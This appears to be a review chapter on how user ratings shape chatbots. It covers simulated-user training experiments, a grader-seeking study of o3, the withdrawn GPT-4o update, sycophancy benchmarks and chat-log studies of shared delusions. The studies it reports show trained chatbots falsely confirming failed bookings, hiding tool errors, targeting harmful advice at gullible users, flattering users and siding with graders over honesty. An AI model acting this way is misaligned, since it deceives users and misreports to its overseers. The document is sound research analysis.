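User feedback also gives a company information it would struggle to get elsewhere. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested whether users' complaints help a model repair a bad answer. In one part, they had a model insert errors into good answers, such as reversing cause and effect or leaving out a crucial step. The same model and a smaller one then revised the damaged answers with or without feedback about the error. The larger model fixed 96% of them with feedback and 86% without. For the smaller model, the rates were 78% and 43%.

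The second part used complaints from 1,000 real conversations. Feedback raised the share of problems resolved from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. Earlier work by Liu, Zhang and Choi had found such feedback noisy and hard to use. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attributed much of that difficulty to the language models that researchers use as judges.

To test this, they selected the cases in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, and had a strong model compare the two revisions. In the real conversations, it chose the fixed answer in only 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's. Guessing would not necessarily score 50%, because the judge could also declare a tie, but these results are poor given that the fixed answer was the right choice every time. Replacing users with a model judge would therefore remove some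 of the users' knowledge along with their bias.

The evidence from real conversations is weaker than the evidence from the inserted errors. The model that inserted each error also wrote the feedback, so it described a real fault. A real user may be mistaken, but the study counted a problem as resolved if the revision addressed the complaint. If a customer wrongly insisted that the returns period was still 30 days, a revision that agreed could count as a success. The automated check for resolved problems also agreed only weakly with human reviewers on the real data.

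Don-Yehiya and colleagues also removed all positive feedback before the test, since they wanted to know how to improve answers. Their results therefore support learning from complaints but don't show how much a company can learn from praise.

### Stricter users with steady preferences

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found that users became harder to please over time on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. Visitors can choose one answer, call it a tie or say that both are bad. They analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models that did not change during that time.

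For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The increase remained after the researchers accounted for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts. It also appeared among returning voters, whom they identified by network address. Newcomers in 2024 were stricter from their first vote than newcomers in 2023. Chen and colleagues think that people raised their standards as better models appeared.

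The stronger model's share of the 2024 votes that picked a winner, however, showed no trend. This matters because preference training responds only to the difference in reward between answers. If approval of the outdated answer about returns fell from 80% to 70% and approval of the current one fell from 70% to 60%, the ten-point gap and its effect on the chatbot would remain.

If users become stricter, a company that compares ratings over time can still draw the wrong conclusions. A chatbot that hasn't changed will seem to get worse, and an old thumbs-up may reflect a standard that users no longer apply. An A/B test largely avoids this problem because both groups rate their versions during the same period. The Arena records contain no prompts or answers, so they can't show whether voters became stricter about accuracy, style or something else.

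### How approval can be both informative and biased

These findings are compatible because approval can favour correct answers overall and still favour wrong ones on particular questions. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and starts with an even chance of being right on each. On 90 of them, users hold no mistaken belief and prefer the correct answer in 75% of comparisons. On the other ten, they believe something false and prefer the wrong answer in 60%. The correct answer wins 71.5% of all comparisons, so the feedback is informative overall.

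Training the chatbot on these preferences with β at 0.5 raises its chance of being right from 50% to 90% on the 90 questions and lowers it from 50% to 31% on the other ten. Overall accuracy rises from 50% to 84%, so a company that looked only at the average would conclude that the feedback had worked. The example treats each question separately, whereas a real reward model also applies what it learns from one question to others. Training on the 90 questions might improve the chatbot's answers to the ten, or a preference for agreement learned from the ten might spread to the 90.

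A company can check a written correction such as "the policy changed in June" against its records, but a thumbs-up on the old answer gives it nothing specific to check. Corrections also come only from users who notice a problem, not from customers who thank an agent without knowing that the task failed.

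## Training experiments with simulated users

Most experiments with people stop once the participants have rated the answers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) went further in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly training a chatbot on its users' ratings. Language models played the users, so the researchers could run the whole loop without exposing anyone to the resulting chatbot.

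### One round of training

The main chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training. Each round began with a new batch of conversations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written nearly 130,000 opening situations for them, and none was repeated within a run. A second model, instructed to take the user's point of view, rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and trained the chatbot on both groups. The updated chatbot then held the next batch of conversations.

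The experiments used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings better than Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) because it learns from single answers marked good or bad. In early trials, training the chatbot to imitate the best-rated conversations gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably.

There were four settings:

- **Therapy talk:** a user with a problem such as gambling or drinking wants encouragement to give in to it.
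- **Booking assistance:** a user asks for a flight, hotel, restaurant table or event ticket.
- **Action advice:** a user is unsure about doing something risky for the first time, such as skipping a medicine.
- **Political questions:** a user asks for the chatbot's opinion on a contested topic.

Another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct played the users, except in action advice, where the researchers found it too unrealistic and used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

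Training continued until the ratings levelled off. The researchers then examined the highest-rated version, since a company would probably release that one. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings and grew more extreme as training went on. The simulated users kept the same instructions throughout, so the experiments leave out any drift in what users believe or want.

### Bookings that never happened

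In booking assistance, the chatbot collects the details and sends a request to a booking tool, which returns an error. The simulated user can't see the request or the error, and tends to give a low rating if the chatbot mentions the error.

After training, the chatbot had three main ways of avoiding that low rating. It could falsely report that the booking had gone through, as it did for a couple who wanted a rooftop table for their anniversary, even though the error message included an instruction not to give false information. It could discourage the user from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. Or it could ignore the error and ask for more details.

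The original chatbot rarely behaved like this, and KTO could reinforce only answers the chatbot produced. The formula for preference training suggests how a rare answer can still quickly become common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users rate a false confirmation 0.9 on average and an honest report of the error 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. With β at 0.1, one round of training multiplies the odds of the false confirmation by e⁵, or about 148. If the chatbot gave that answer 1% of the time, its share would rise to 60% after one round and above 99% after a second round with an updated reference model. KTO doesn't follow the formula exactly, but a large enough gap in approval can outweigh a low starting frequency.

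The set-up is artificial in that the tool failed every time, so the chatbot could never get a good rating by making a real booking. In an ordinary service, most bookings succeed, so failures would supply only a small part of the training data. But the chatbot would still learn to respond to those failures with the answers users preferred.

This setting also doesn't depend on gullible or unusual users. Anyone who can't see the error may give a good rating to a false booking confirmation, and will find out only later, at the restaurant. Service agents trained on customer reactions have the same problem. A company could catch false confirmations by checking them against its booking records, but the simulated ratings never included such a check.

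Williams and colleagues also gave the trained chatbot a hidden scratchpad for planning its replies. It then stopped inventing booking details but still left out the error. While planning one reply about a trip to Bali, it reasoned that mentioning the error would not be helpful.

### Agreement with every political side

The political questions came from simulated liberals, conservatives, socialists and members of the alt-right. Each question looked neutral, but its wording revealed the user's view. One user, for instance, expressed worry that children were losing handwriting and mental arithmetic skills, then asked about technology in schools.

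The chatbot often agreed with users before training, and it agreed more afterwards, including with extreme views. When one user asked whether violence is sometimes necessary for social change, the trained chatbot said it was and praised Stalin for crushing his opponents. Only one of the four user groups got answers so objectionable that the researchers expected a harm filter to catch them. For the other three, training mostly changed how strongly the chatbot took the user's side.

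When a chatbot agrees with users more often on such questions, its answers depend on who is asking. This doesn't necessarily mean more factual errors, since many of the questions have no correct answer. A company that averaged the answers over all its users might see no political slant, because the slants would partly cancel.

This result qualifies Törnberg and colleagues' finding that pooling feedback from opposing audiences kept chatbots from drifting apart. Here a single chatbot was trained on feedback from all four groups, but it still didn't converge on compromise answers. The questions indicated which side a user was on, so the chatbot could give each group the answers that group approved of.

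### When only 2% of users are susceptible

Few people would give a high rating to a therapist who encouraged a relapse, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the users in therapy talk susceptible, meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement, and had the others prefer sound advice. The chatbot could read notes on each user, similar to those in a product with memory. The notes described susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

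Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. In one comparison, a gullible and an independent version of the same simulated man described shouting at his staff and his wife. The chatbot told the gullible version that his family and staff were to blame, but helped the independent version look for the causes of his anger.

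The share of susceptible users made almost no difference to how badly the chatbot treated them. Williams and colleagues suggest in a blog post on the paper that the absolute number of such users in the training data probably matters more than their share. If so, sensible ratings from most users do little to protect a service with hundreds of millions of users.

The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour even faster in a follow-up where the notes didn't mention gullibility. There were equal numbers of both kinds of user, and the notes differed only in whether the user liked red or blue. In another follow-up, both groups began with identical situations, so the chatbot had to rely on what users wrote next. It gave harmful responses in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others. When the chatbot can't reliably tell the groups apart, it therefore also gives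 some harmful responses to people whose own ratings would have discouraged such responses.

### What standard tests registered

Williams and colleagues ran three public tests on the chatbot before and after training. The first measures how much its accuracy on quiz questions shifts when the user hints at an answer. The second measures how much its feedback on a poem, argument or solution changes when the user claims to like it or to have written it. The third measures the share of unfinished sentences that the chatbot completes in a toxic way at least once in 25 attempts. Lower scores are better on all three.

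| Chatbot | Quiz answers | Feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Booking assistance | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Action advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, all users susceptible | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% susceptible | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, safety data added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

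The booking chatbot scored the same as the original, even though it had learned to invent reservations. The therapy chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored slightly better than before, and the action-advice chatbot improved on every test. A company that relied on these tests would have had no reason to withhold any of the three.

The researchers conclude that such training often has no effect on standard scores. That is a little too strong for political questions, where the quiz score rose by almost two thirds. The quiz does seem able to detect a general tendency to agree, but it is much less likely to detect behaviour that appears only after a failed booking or with a particular kind of user, because its questions include neither.

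### Adding safety data and filtering the ratings

As a possible remedy, the researchers mixed safety examples from two public collections into each round of training. These examples made up as much as 75% of the data in some runs. This reduced the harm slightly in some settings but did little overall. In therapy talk, test scores improved a great deal (last row of the table), but the chatbot still encouraged harmful behaviour, so anyone judging by those scores would have thought the remedy had worked.

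The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried several versions, including one with a finer scale of harm and one that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was best everywhere, and it failed in two different ways.

In therapy talk and political questions, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that remained. If mildly indulgent answers consistently get better ratings than firm ones, training can make the chatbot more indulgent than any example in its training data. By the end of training in therapy talk, the filter was rejecting almost every conversation. A company that used the same filter on live replies could have blocked most of them, but very few replies would then have reached users.

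In booking assistance and action advice, the filter missed the subtler behaviour. It caught false confirmations, so the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. One user wanted a weekend pass for a film festival but wondered whether the subtitles would be tiring. Without the filter, the trained chatbot invented dates and a $50 price. With the filter, it agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. A customer would probably be less likely to recognise the second answer as a failure, because it contains no false claim to check. The researchers had told the filter that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding an error counted as deception, but this didn't help much.

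### How far the results carry over

Llama-3-8B-Instruct was small even in 2024. Williams and colleagues repeated the experiments with three of Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and again found a large increase in harmful behaviour. The result is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one model, although 27 billion parameters is still modest. The researchers expect better training methods to make the problem worse, because such methods would be better at finding whatever earns approval. Their attempts at longer conversations, of up to ten turns, were too unstable to test that prediction, and harm did not increase much beyond the level seen with one or two turns.

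The simulated users are a more serious weakness. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found that models trained as assistants are poor at simulating users, and that better assistants are worse at it. When they used a model built to imitate users instead, GPT-4o's score on simulated coding and maths conversations fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. But they studied how users write, and their results don't show whether simulated ratings are more or less lenient than real ones.

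Williams and colleagues concede that parts of their set-up are unrealistic. In action advice, for instance, users who took the risk always had a good experience and then rated the chatbot more highly. They respond that they wanted to show what can happen, not how often it does, and that a small minority of such users is enough. In therapy talk, the 2% result supports the claim that a small minority is enough, but it does not show that 2% of users on real services are like these, or that their ratings are consistent enough for a chatbot to learn from.

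The researchers did not experiment on real users, citing cost and ethics. They point instead to a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human judgments made models better at convincing people of wrong answers. They also note that some of the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging people towards serious harm occurred on companion apps whose makers were known to optimise for user feedback. This suggests a link, but companion apps may also attract more vulnerable users, and nobody has shown that optimising for feedback caused the harmful replies.

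The experiments also differ from commercial practice because simulated approval was the main training signal, and in most runs the only one. When Meta combined predicted hearts with rewards for helpfulness and safety, its chatbot became bubblier and less helpful, a much milder failure than recommending drugs. OpenAI also combined several rewards for its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but withdrew the update because it flattered users. The simulations are therefore good evidence that the mechanism works when approval dominates training, but weak evidence of how much weight approval must have in a mixed reward to produce the same effect.

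### Learning to side with the grader

Besides teaching a model which answers score well, training could teach it the more general habit of working out what its grader wants and supplying it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for this habit in o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. They used four versions of the model saved during a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training.

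The habit is hard to detect when the grader rewards what the developers want, because a model that follows either one behaves the same. To make the two conflict, the researchers trained one copy each of an early and a late version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They trained a second copy of each on documents with the two preferences swapped. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task.

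The early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the effect of the grader's supposed preference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

Højmark and colleagues also tested all four versions on harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, where the grader's preference conflicted with that of users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader more often in every pairing, though the increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. When the conflict did not involve the grader, such as between users and leadership, the versions' choices changed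 much less. This makes it less likely that the increase came only from later versions being better at absorbing the documents.

An automated program graded the code and no users rated anything, so the study can't show that training on thumbs-up clicks makes a chatbot seek approval. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the situations they tested, and suggest that a model might follow simple cues about user satisfaction in ordinary chat while reasoning explicitly about graders in coding tasks. If reasoning about graders did carry over to user ratings, the chatbot would try to work out what each user would approve of. The therapy chatbot behaved much like this when it used its notes to choose between good and bad advice, though it might have done so without representing the user as a grader.

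### Training on real conversations

Real user reactions can also improve a model. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models without ratings, using 14,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Their method compares how likely the model finds each word of an answer before and after it sees the user's next message. Training then makes a word more likely if seeing the message raised its probability, and less likely if seeing the message lowered it. If a user asks for a bare yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains, the model learns to drop the extra words.

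One of the models, Qwen3-8B, improved by 0.8 to 2.6 points on all five benchmark scores, which covered general answer quality, following instructions, hard maths and coding prompts, creative writing and knowledge. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on general answer quality but lost 1.2 on the hard prompts. The researchers had chosen conversations with signs of feedback, such as complaints and requests for changes. With a random sample instead, Qwen3-8B still improved at following instructions but lost 0.6 points on the hard prompts.

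The useful information seems to have come from the users' reactions. Training Qwen3-4B simply to imitate the answers in the same conversations lowered its score for general answer quality from 37.9 to 18.9. Many of those answers came from older, weaker models, and users had expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. A company that trained a model to imitate every past answer would be teaching it to repeat those failures.

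These results and the simulations test different things, so they don't contradict each other. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained their models once, on old conversations with other chatbots, so the models never learned from reactions to their own answers. None of the five scores measures whether a model agrees with a mistaken user. The researchers warn that follow-up messages may reward evasive or misleading answers, and that their method can't by itself tell well-meant feedback from attempts at manipulation.

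The researchers also used simulated users to test how quickly a model can adapt to one person. After 50 exchanges with a user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat the original in more than 85% of comparisons. In another run, the user's taste reversed after 250 exchanges, and the model soon adapted. This suggests that users can correct outdated preferences by reacting differently, but their reactions are less useful when they haven't noticed a change, such as a new returns policy.

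Those experiments concerned style, but *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that ratings from very few users can also change a model's factual answers for everyone.

In the work on real conversations, the method usually produced almost no change when a user simply moved on to another subject. Occasionally, though, it slightly reinforced the previous answer, especially words the model had produced with low confidence. Kleine Buening and colleagues infer that the model often treats a change of subject as neutral or mildly favourable. A customer who believes a wrong answer about returns and then asks about delivery could therefore make that answer a little more likely without praising it. The researchers didn't test whether such small effects add up over many conversations.

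## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew within days of its release, is the best-documented case of user ratings making a deployed chatbot behave worse. Nearly everything known about the causes comes from two accounts by OpenAI, which published almost none of its data, so nobody outside the company could check it.

### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI, also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. This made it a risk to people who sought personal advice, a use OpenAI admitted it had not been focusing on.

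OpenAI monitored early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before every conversation. This quickly reduced much of the harm but did not change the model's weights. On Monday 28 April OpenAI started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

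In its first explanation, on 29 April, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. It published a longer account on 2 May, with details of the training and the decision to launch.

### What changed in training

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

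An invented example shows how changes that look harmless one at a time can do this together. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.2 higher than a flattering one in the combined reward, the model starts out equally likely to give either, and β is 0.1. After training, the model gives the flattering reply 12% of the time. Suppose also that each of three changes cuts the frank reply's lead by 0.08. Any one of them would raise that figure to 23%, which a company could easily miss if it wasn't measuring flattery. All three would put the frank reply 0.04 behind and raise the figure to 60%.

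OpenAI has not disclosed what its primary signal measured or how it weighted each signal. It is also unclear how new the use of ratings was. The first account describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a regular part of how the company teaches its models, while the second describes a reward signal that this update introduced. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used ratings in a weaker way, such as choosing examples for fine-tuning, but neither account explains this.

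The roles of memory and fresher data are even less clear. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it does so broadly. It did not explain how fresher data might have contributed. Companies normally want fresher data because a model trained on recent text is less likely to give outdated answers.

### Approval as a reason to launch

User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI gave the finished model to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the model anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

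The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks used in training. If training teaches a model to earn more thumbs-up, a test that counts them will show an improvement even if the answers have only become more pleasing. The other measures, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, were not much more independent, because flattery can raise those too, as Cheng and colleagues' results suggest.

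Averages can also hide harm to a minority. If an update raised approval by two points among 98% of users and lowered it by 30 points among the other 2%, overall approval would still rise by about 1.4 points. OpenAI hasn't published the size, length or results of the test, so outsiders can't tell which of these problems mattered most.

OpenAI could have made the wrong launch decision even without the new reward signal, if the model had become sycophantic for some other reason. If OpenAI had acted on its testers' doubts, the fault in training would have affected only the people in the A/B test.

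### Why the offline tests missed it

Before the A/B test, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of prompts covering maths, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, including those on behaviour. But the company had no pre-deployment test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, the published document on how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. OpenAI also had not yet made its research on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, part of the release process.

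The safety tests that could stop a release were mainly designed to detect direct harm by malicious users. A sycophantic model harms people who are asking in good faith, so those tests were unlikely to detect the problem. OpenAI had some tests for false statements and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch. The expert testers were not specifically looking for sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The simulated booking chatbot had passed its standard tests for much the same reason.

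### How much one update can establish

OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and published no experiment to confirm it. The obvious experiment is to train versions with and without each change, much as Meta did with the weight on hearts, and compare how sycophantic they are. OpenAI's judgment and a good deal of other evidence that people reward agreement make it plausible that the thumbs signal contributed, but how much of the sycophancy it caused is unknown.

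The case also covers only one turn of the feedback loop. Users' ratings helped to shape a model, users liked the result in a test, and the company released it. Nothing in either account suggests that ratings of the sycophantic version then trained an even more sycophantic one, and the rollback left little time for that. Nobody has reported the compounding over repeated rounds that appears in theory and simulations. OpenAI also did not publish any measure of factual accuracy for the withdrawn version, so the case is better evidence about flattery and bad advice than about false or outdated facts.

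User feedback also helped to end the episode, so it seems to have both contributed to the fault and exposed it. OpenAI monitored feedback among other signals over the weekend, and thanked the people who had spoken out. The company corrected the fault quickly because anyone reading the replies could see the flattery. A chatbot quoting an outdated returns policy would be much less likely to provoke an outcry.

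### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In its two accounts, OpenAI promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily, add sycophancy tests to its release process, and let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to add an early testing phase for volunteers, give hands-on testers more influence, offer users more choice of personalities, and publish fuller notes on each update. It did not promise to stop using ratings as a reward. Long-term satisfaction should be a better signal than an immediate rating, but only where users eventually discover the mistake in an answer.

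The clearest change came with GPT-5 in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored responses for sycophancy on conversations resembling real use and used that score as a reward signal. Training could then discourage sycophancy directly instead of relying on the primary reward signal to do so. On a fixed set of difficult messages, where lower scores are better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the standard GPT-5 model 0.052 and its slower reasoning version 0.040. OpenAI doesn't explain what a given score means in practice or say whether it used the same scorer in training and testing. If it did, some of the improvement may come from GPT-5 learning to give answers that suit the scorer.

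The figures from early A/B tests are more persuasive. OpenAI measured how common sycophancy was in a random sample of real replies and found it was 69% lower for free users and 75% lower for paying users than with the latest GPT-4o. A/B tests had failed in April because nobody was using them to measure sycophancy, but here they provided useful evidence that it had fallen.

Since GPT-5, user preferences can also affect an answer by changing which model writes it. A router sends each question to either the fast model or the reasoning model, and OpenAI trains it continuously on signals that include which responses users prefer and when they switch models. The signals also include measured correctness, so the router won't necessarily favour the more agreeable model.

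Many users disliked GPT-5. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, recounts complaints from people attached to GPT-4o that the new model had been neutered and had forgotten its rapport with them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that paying users would get GPT-4o back immediately. In October 2025 he promised a version with a personality closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o. Some of those users may have missed GPT-4o's warmth and not its sycophancy, and a chatbot can be warm without agreeing. Still, user approval had again influenced OpenAI's product decisions, this time pulling the company back towards the model it had just tried to improve on.

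OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o. At least 13 lawsuits allege harm from the model, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises an October 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report. The claims concern GPT-4o generally, not only the few days in April, and a reported association between long conversations and a tragedy does not prove that the chatbot caused it.

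OpenAI's later safety work has focused on people in distress. In October 2025 it updated ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 mental-health experts. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the update cut responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65–80%. OpenAI then added tests for mental health and emotional reliance to its standard safety review before release. On the offline mental-health tests, it found GPT-5.1 Instant slightly worse than the October version but better than the August one.

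OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a safer use of feedback. The company collects conversations that users have flagged as containing factual errors and tests whether a new model repeats those errors. The test questions come from users' complaints, but a grader has to judge whether the answers are true. Astra repeated the errors significantly less often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The test leaves out errors that no user noticed.

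### How recent models score

Outside researchers still find plenty of sycophancy, particularly in longer conversations. For *FIGS* (2026), Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues had a language model play users who argue, plead or steer over five messages. In one example, a user anxious about a performance review presses the chatbot to justify manipulating test data. A second language model judged whether the chatbot gave way. Separate scenarios tested whether the chatbot ignored or misrepresented what users shared about their feelings and circumstances.

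| Model | Sycophantic, ordinary instructions | Sycophantic, told to prioritise accuracy | Failed to acknowledge the user properly, ordinary instructions | Failed to acknowledge the user properly, told to prioritise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.8% | 7.2% | 0.9% | 25.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% | 15.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.2% | 7.3% | 1.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 7.4% | 5.5% | 41.8% |
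| Grok 4.6 | 26.2% | 0.8% | 26.4% | 40.0% |

These rates are far higher than anyone should expect in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failure and counted even one overgenerous clause as a failure. The rate of serious failures was about 21% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 5% for GPT-6 Astra, so the newer model's lead is larger than the headline figures suggest. Only 6% of the failures that the judge pinpointed were in the chatbot's first reply, so a company that tested only single replies would miss most of them. This is another reason offline tests can look good.

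The effect of the accuracy instruction is relevant to OpenAI's Sunday-night repair. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5 system card that system prompts have a more limited effect than training, but changing the prompt here removed most of the sycophancy from every model in the table. It also made most of them colder. A third prompt, which asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth, reduced GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy to 8.2% with no failures of acknowledgement, although Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules.

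Models are more likely to assert a false claim the longer a user argues for it. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) simulated a user who is sure of something false and keeps arguing for up to 25 turns. GPT-5.6 Terra, from the same family as Sol, asserted the false claim on 25 of 100 questions within five turns and on 65 within 25. It was still the most resistant of the four commercial models, as the other three did so on 74 to 97. When the false belief was a stereotype about a group, Terra asserted it on 20 of 100 questions, never within the first five turns.

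In the models whose reasoning Tang and colleagues could read, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50–89% of the collapses they analysed, so better knowledge alone would not have prevented these failures. When a user kept insisting that traffic lights detect cars by weight, one DeepSeek model identified agreement as a lie in its reasoning but agreed anyway.

Most such studies test models through an API, the interface for developers, rather than the public app. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, submitted the same personal conflicts through both. Across four kinds of sycophancy combined, ChatGPT-5.3 was sycophantic in 81.6% of cases in the app and 63.6% through the API. Some of what they counted, such as softened criticism, may be ordinary tact. But their strictest measure was how often the chatbot cleared both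 people of blame in the same dispute when each told their side, and this happened about 24 percentage points more often in the app.

Claude and Gemini were also more sycophantic in their apps overall, while DeepSeek was less sycophantic in its app. The apps add their own instructions and other features, but the study could not identify which of these caused the difference. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an earlier comparison, used simulated 20-turn conversations and counted mainly overt praise. Klem and Peters report that GPT-4o's average intensity in that audit was 1.66 in ChatGPT and 1.98 through the API, while GPT-5 scored 0.78 and 0.77. These results independently support OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 flatters less. They also mean that API tests can either overstate or understate sycophancy in the apps, so a low API score is weak evidence about what ChatGPT's users see.

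## Chat logs: do users and chatbots reinforce each other?

Tests with scripted or simulated users show how a chatbot reacts to a person, but not how a real person reacts to the chatbot. Real chat logs record both. Within one conversation, any feedback loop has to work through the text, since each side reads what the other has written before replying.

### A delusion shared with a chatbot

Psychiatrists use the term *folie à deux* for a delusion that two people share and strengthen in each other. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) argue that a person and a chatbot can do something similar. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his colleagues are plotting against him. The chatbot was trained on ratings from people who like agreement, so it treats his suspicion as reasonable. He takes this as confirmation from a well-informed outsider and writes back with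 more conviction, and the chatbot agrees again. Dohnány and colleagues expect the risk to be greatest for people who are isolated or who form firm beliefs on little evidence.

Much of this argument rests on earlier findings, such as Glickman and Sharot's result that people adopt a machine's bias. The new data come from 300 simulated ten-turn conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini. One copy played a user with some degree of paranoia about an incident at work. The other played a chatbot with one of six assigned conversational styles, ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Each side's paranoia increased the other's. But some of the chatbots had been told to reinforce paranoia, so the simulation shows that a model can take part in such a loop but not that an ordinary chatbot would.

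Two of the researchers have seen similar patterns in patients at British mental health clinics. They acknowledge that such cases provide little evidence about cause, and they call much of their proposal speculative. The obvious alternative is that these people would have become delusional anyway, and the chatbot supplied only the subject of their delusions, as radio and television have for other patients.

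### Four paths of influence

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) compared these explanations using 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. The participants were recruited through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them, and through contacts in the media. Ten had mostly used GPT-4o and one GPT-5, and the model was unknown for the other eight.

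A language model flagged messages that endorsed a delusion, meaning that the writer seemed to believe something impossible or highly implausible. It flagged 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots'. These labels are rough, because about a third of the flagged user messages and about a quarter of the flagged chatbot messages were wrongly flagged when judged against three human raters.

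The statistical model assumes that every delusional message gives later messages a push that fades over time. The user can influence the chatbot, the chatbot can influence the user, and each can influence its own later messages. For each speaker:

log-odds of a delusional message = baseline + strength × remaining push from the other side + strength × remaining push from the speaker's own messages

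Each of the four paths has its own strength and fades at its own rate. If new delusional messages arrive before the effects of earlier ones have faded, the effects add up. The table lists the published half-life estimates and the effects of a single message, calculated from them for a typical participant. The last column converts the average accumulated effect in the actual chats from log-odds to odds.

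| Path | Half-life, in turns of the affected speaker | Odds of a delusional next message multiplied by | Odds for the third message multiplied by | Average accumulated effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 0.46 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Chatbot on user | 0.81 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| User on own messages | 2.40 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Chatbot on own messages | 2.52 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 3.0 |

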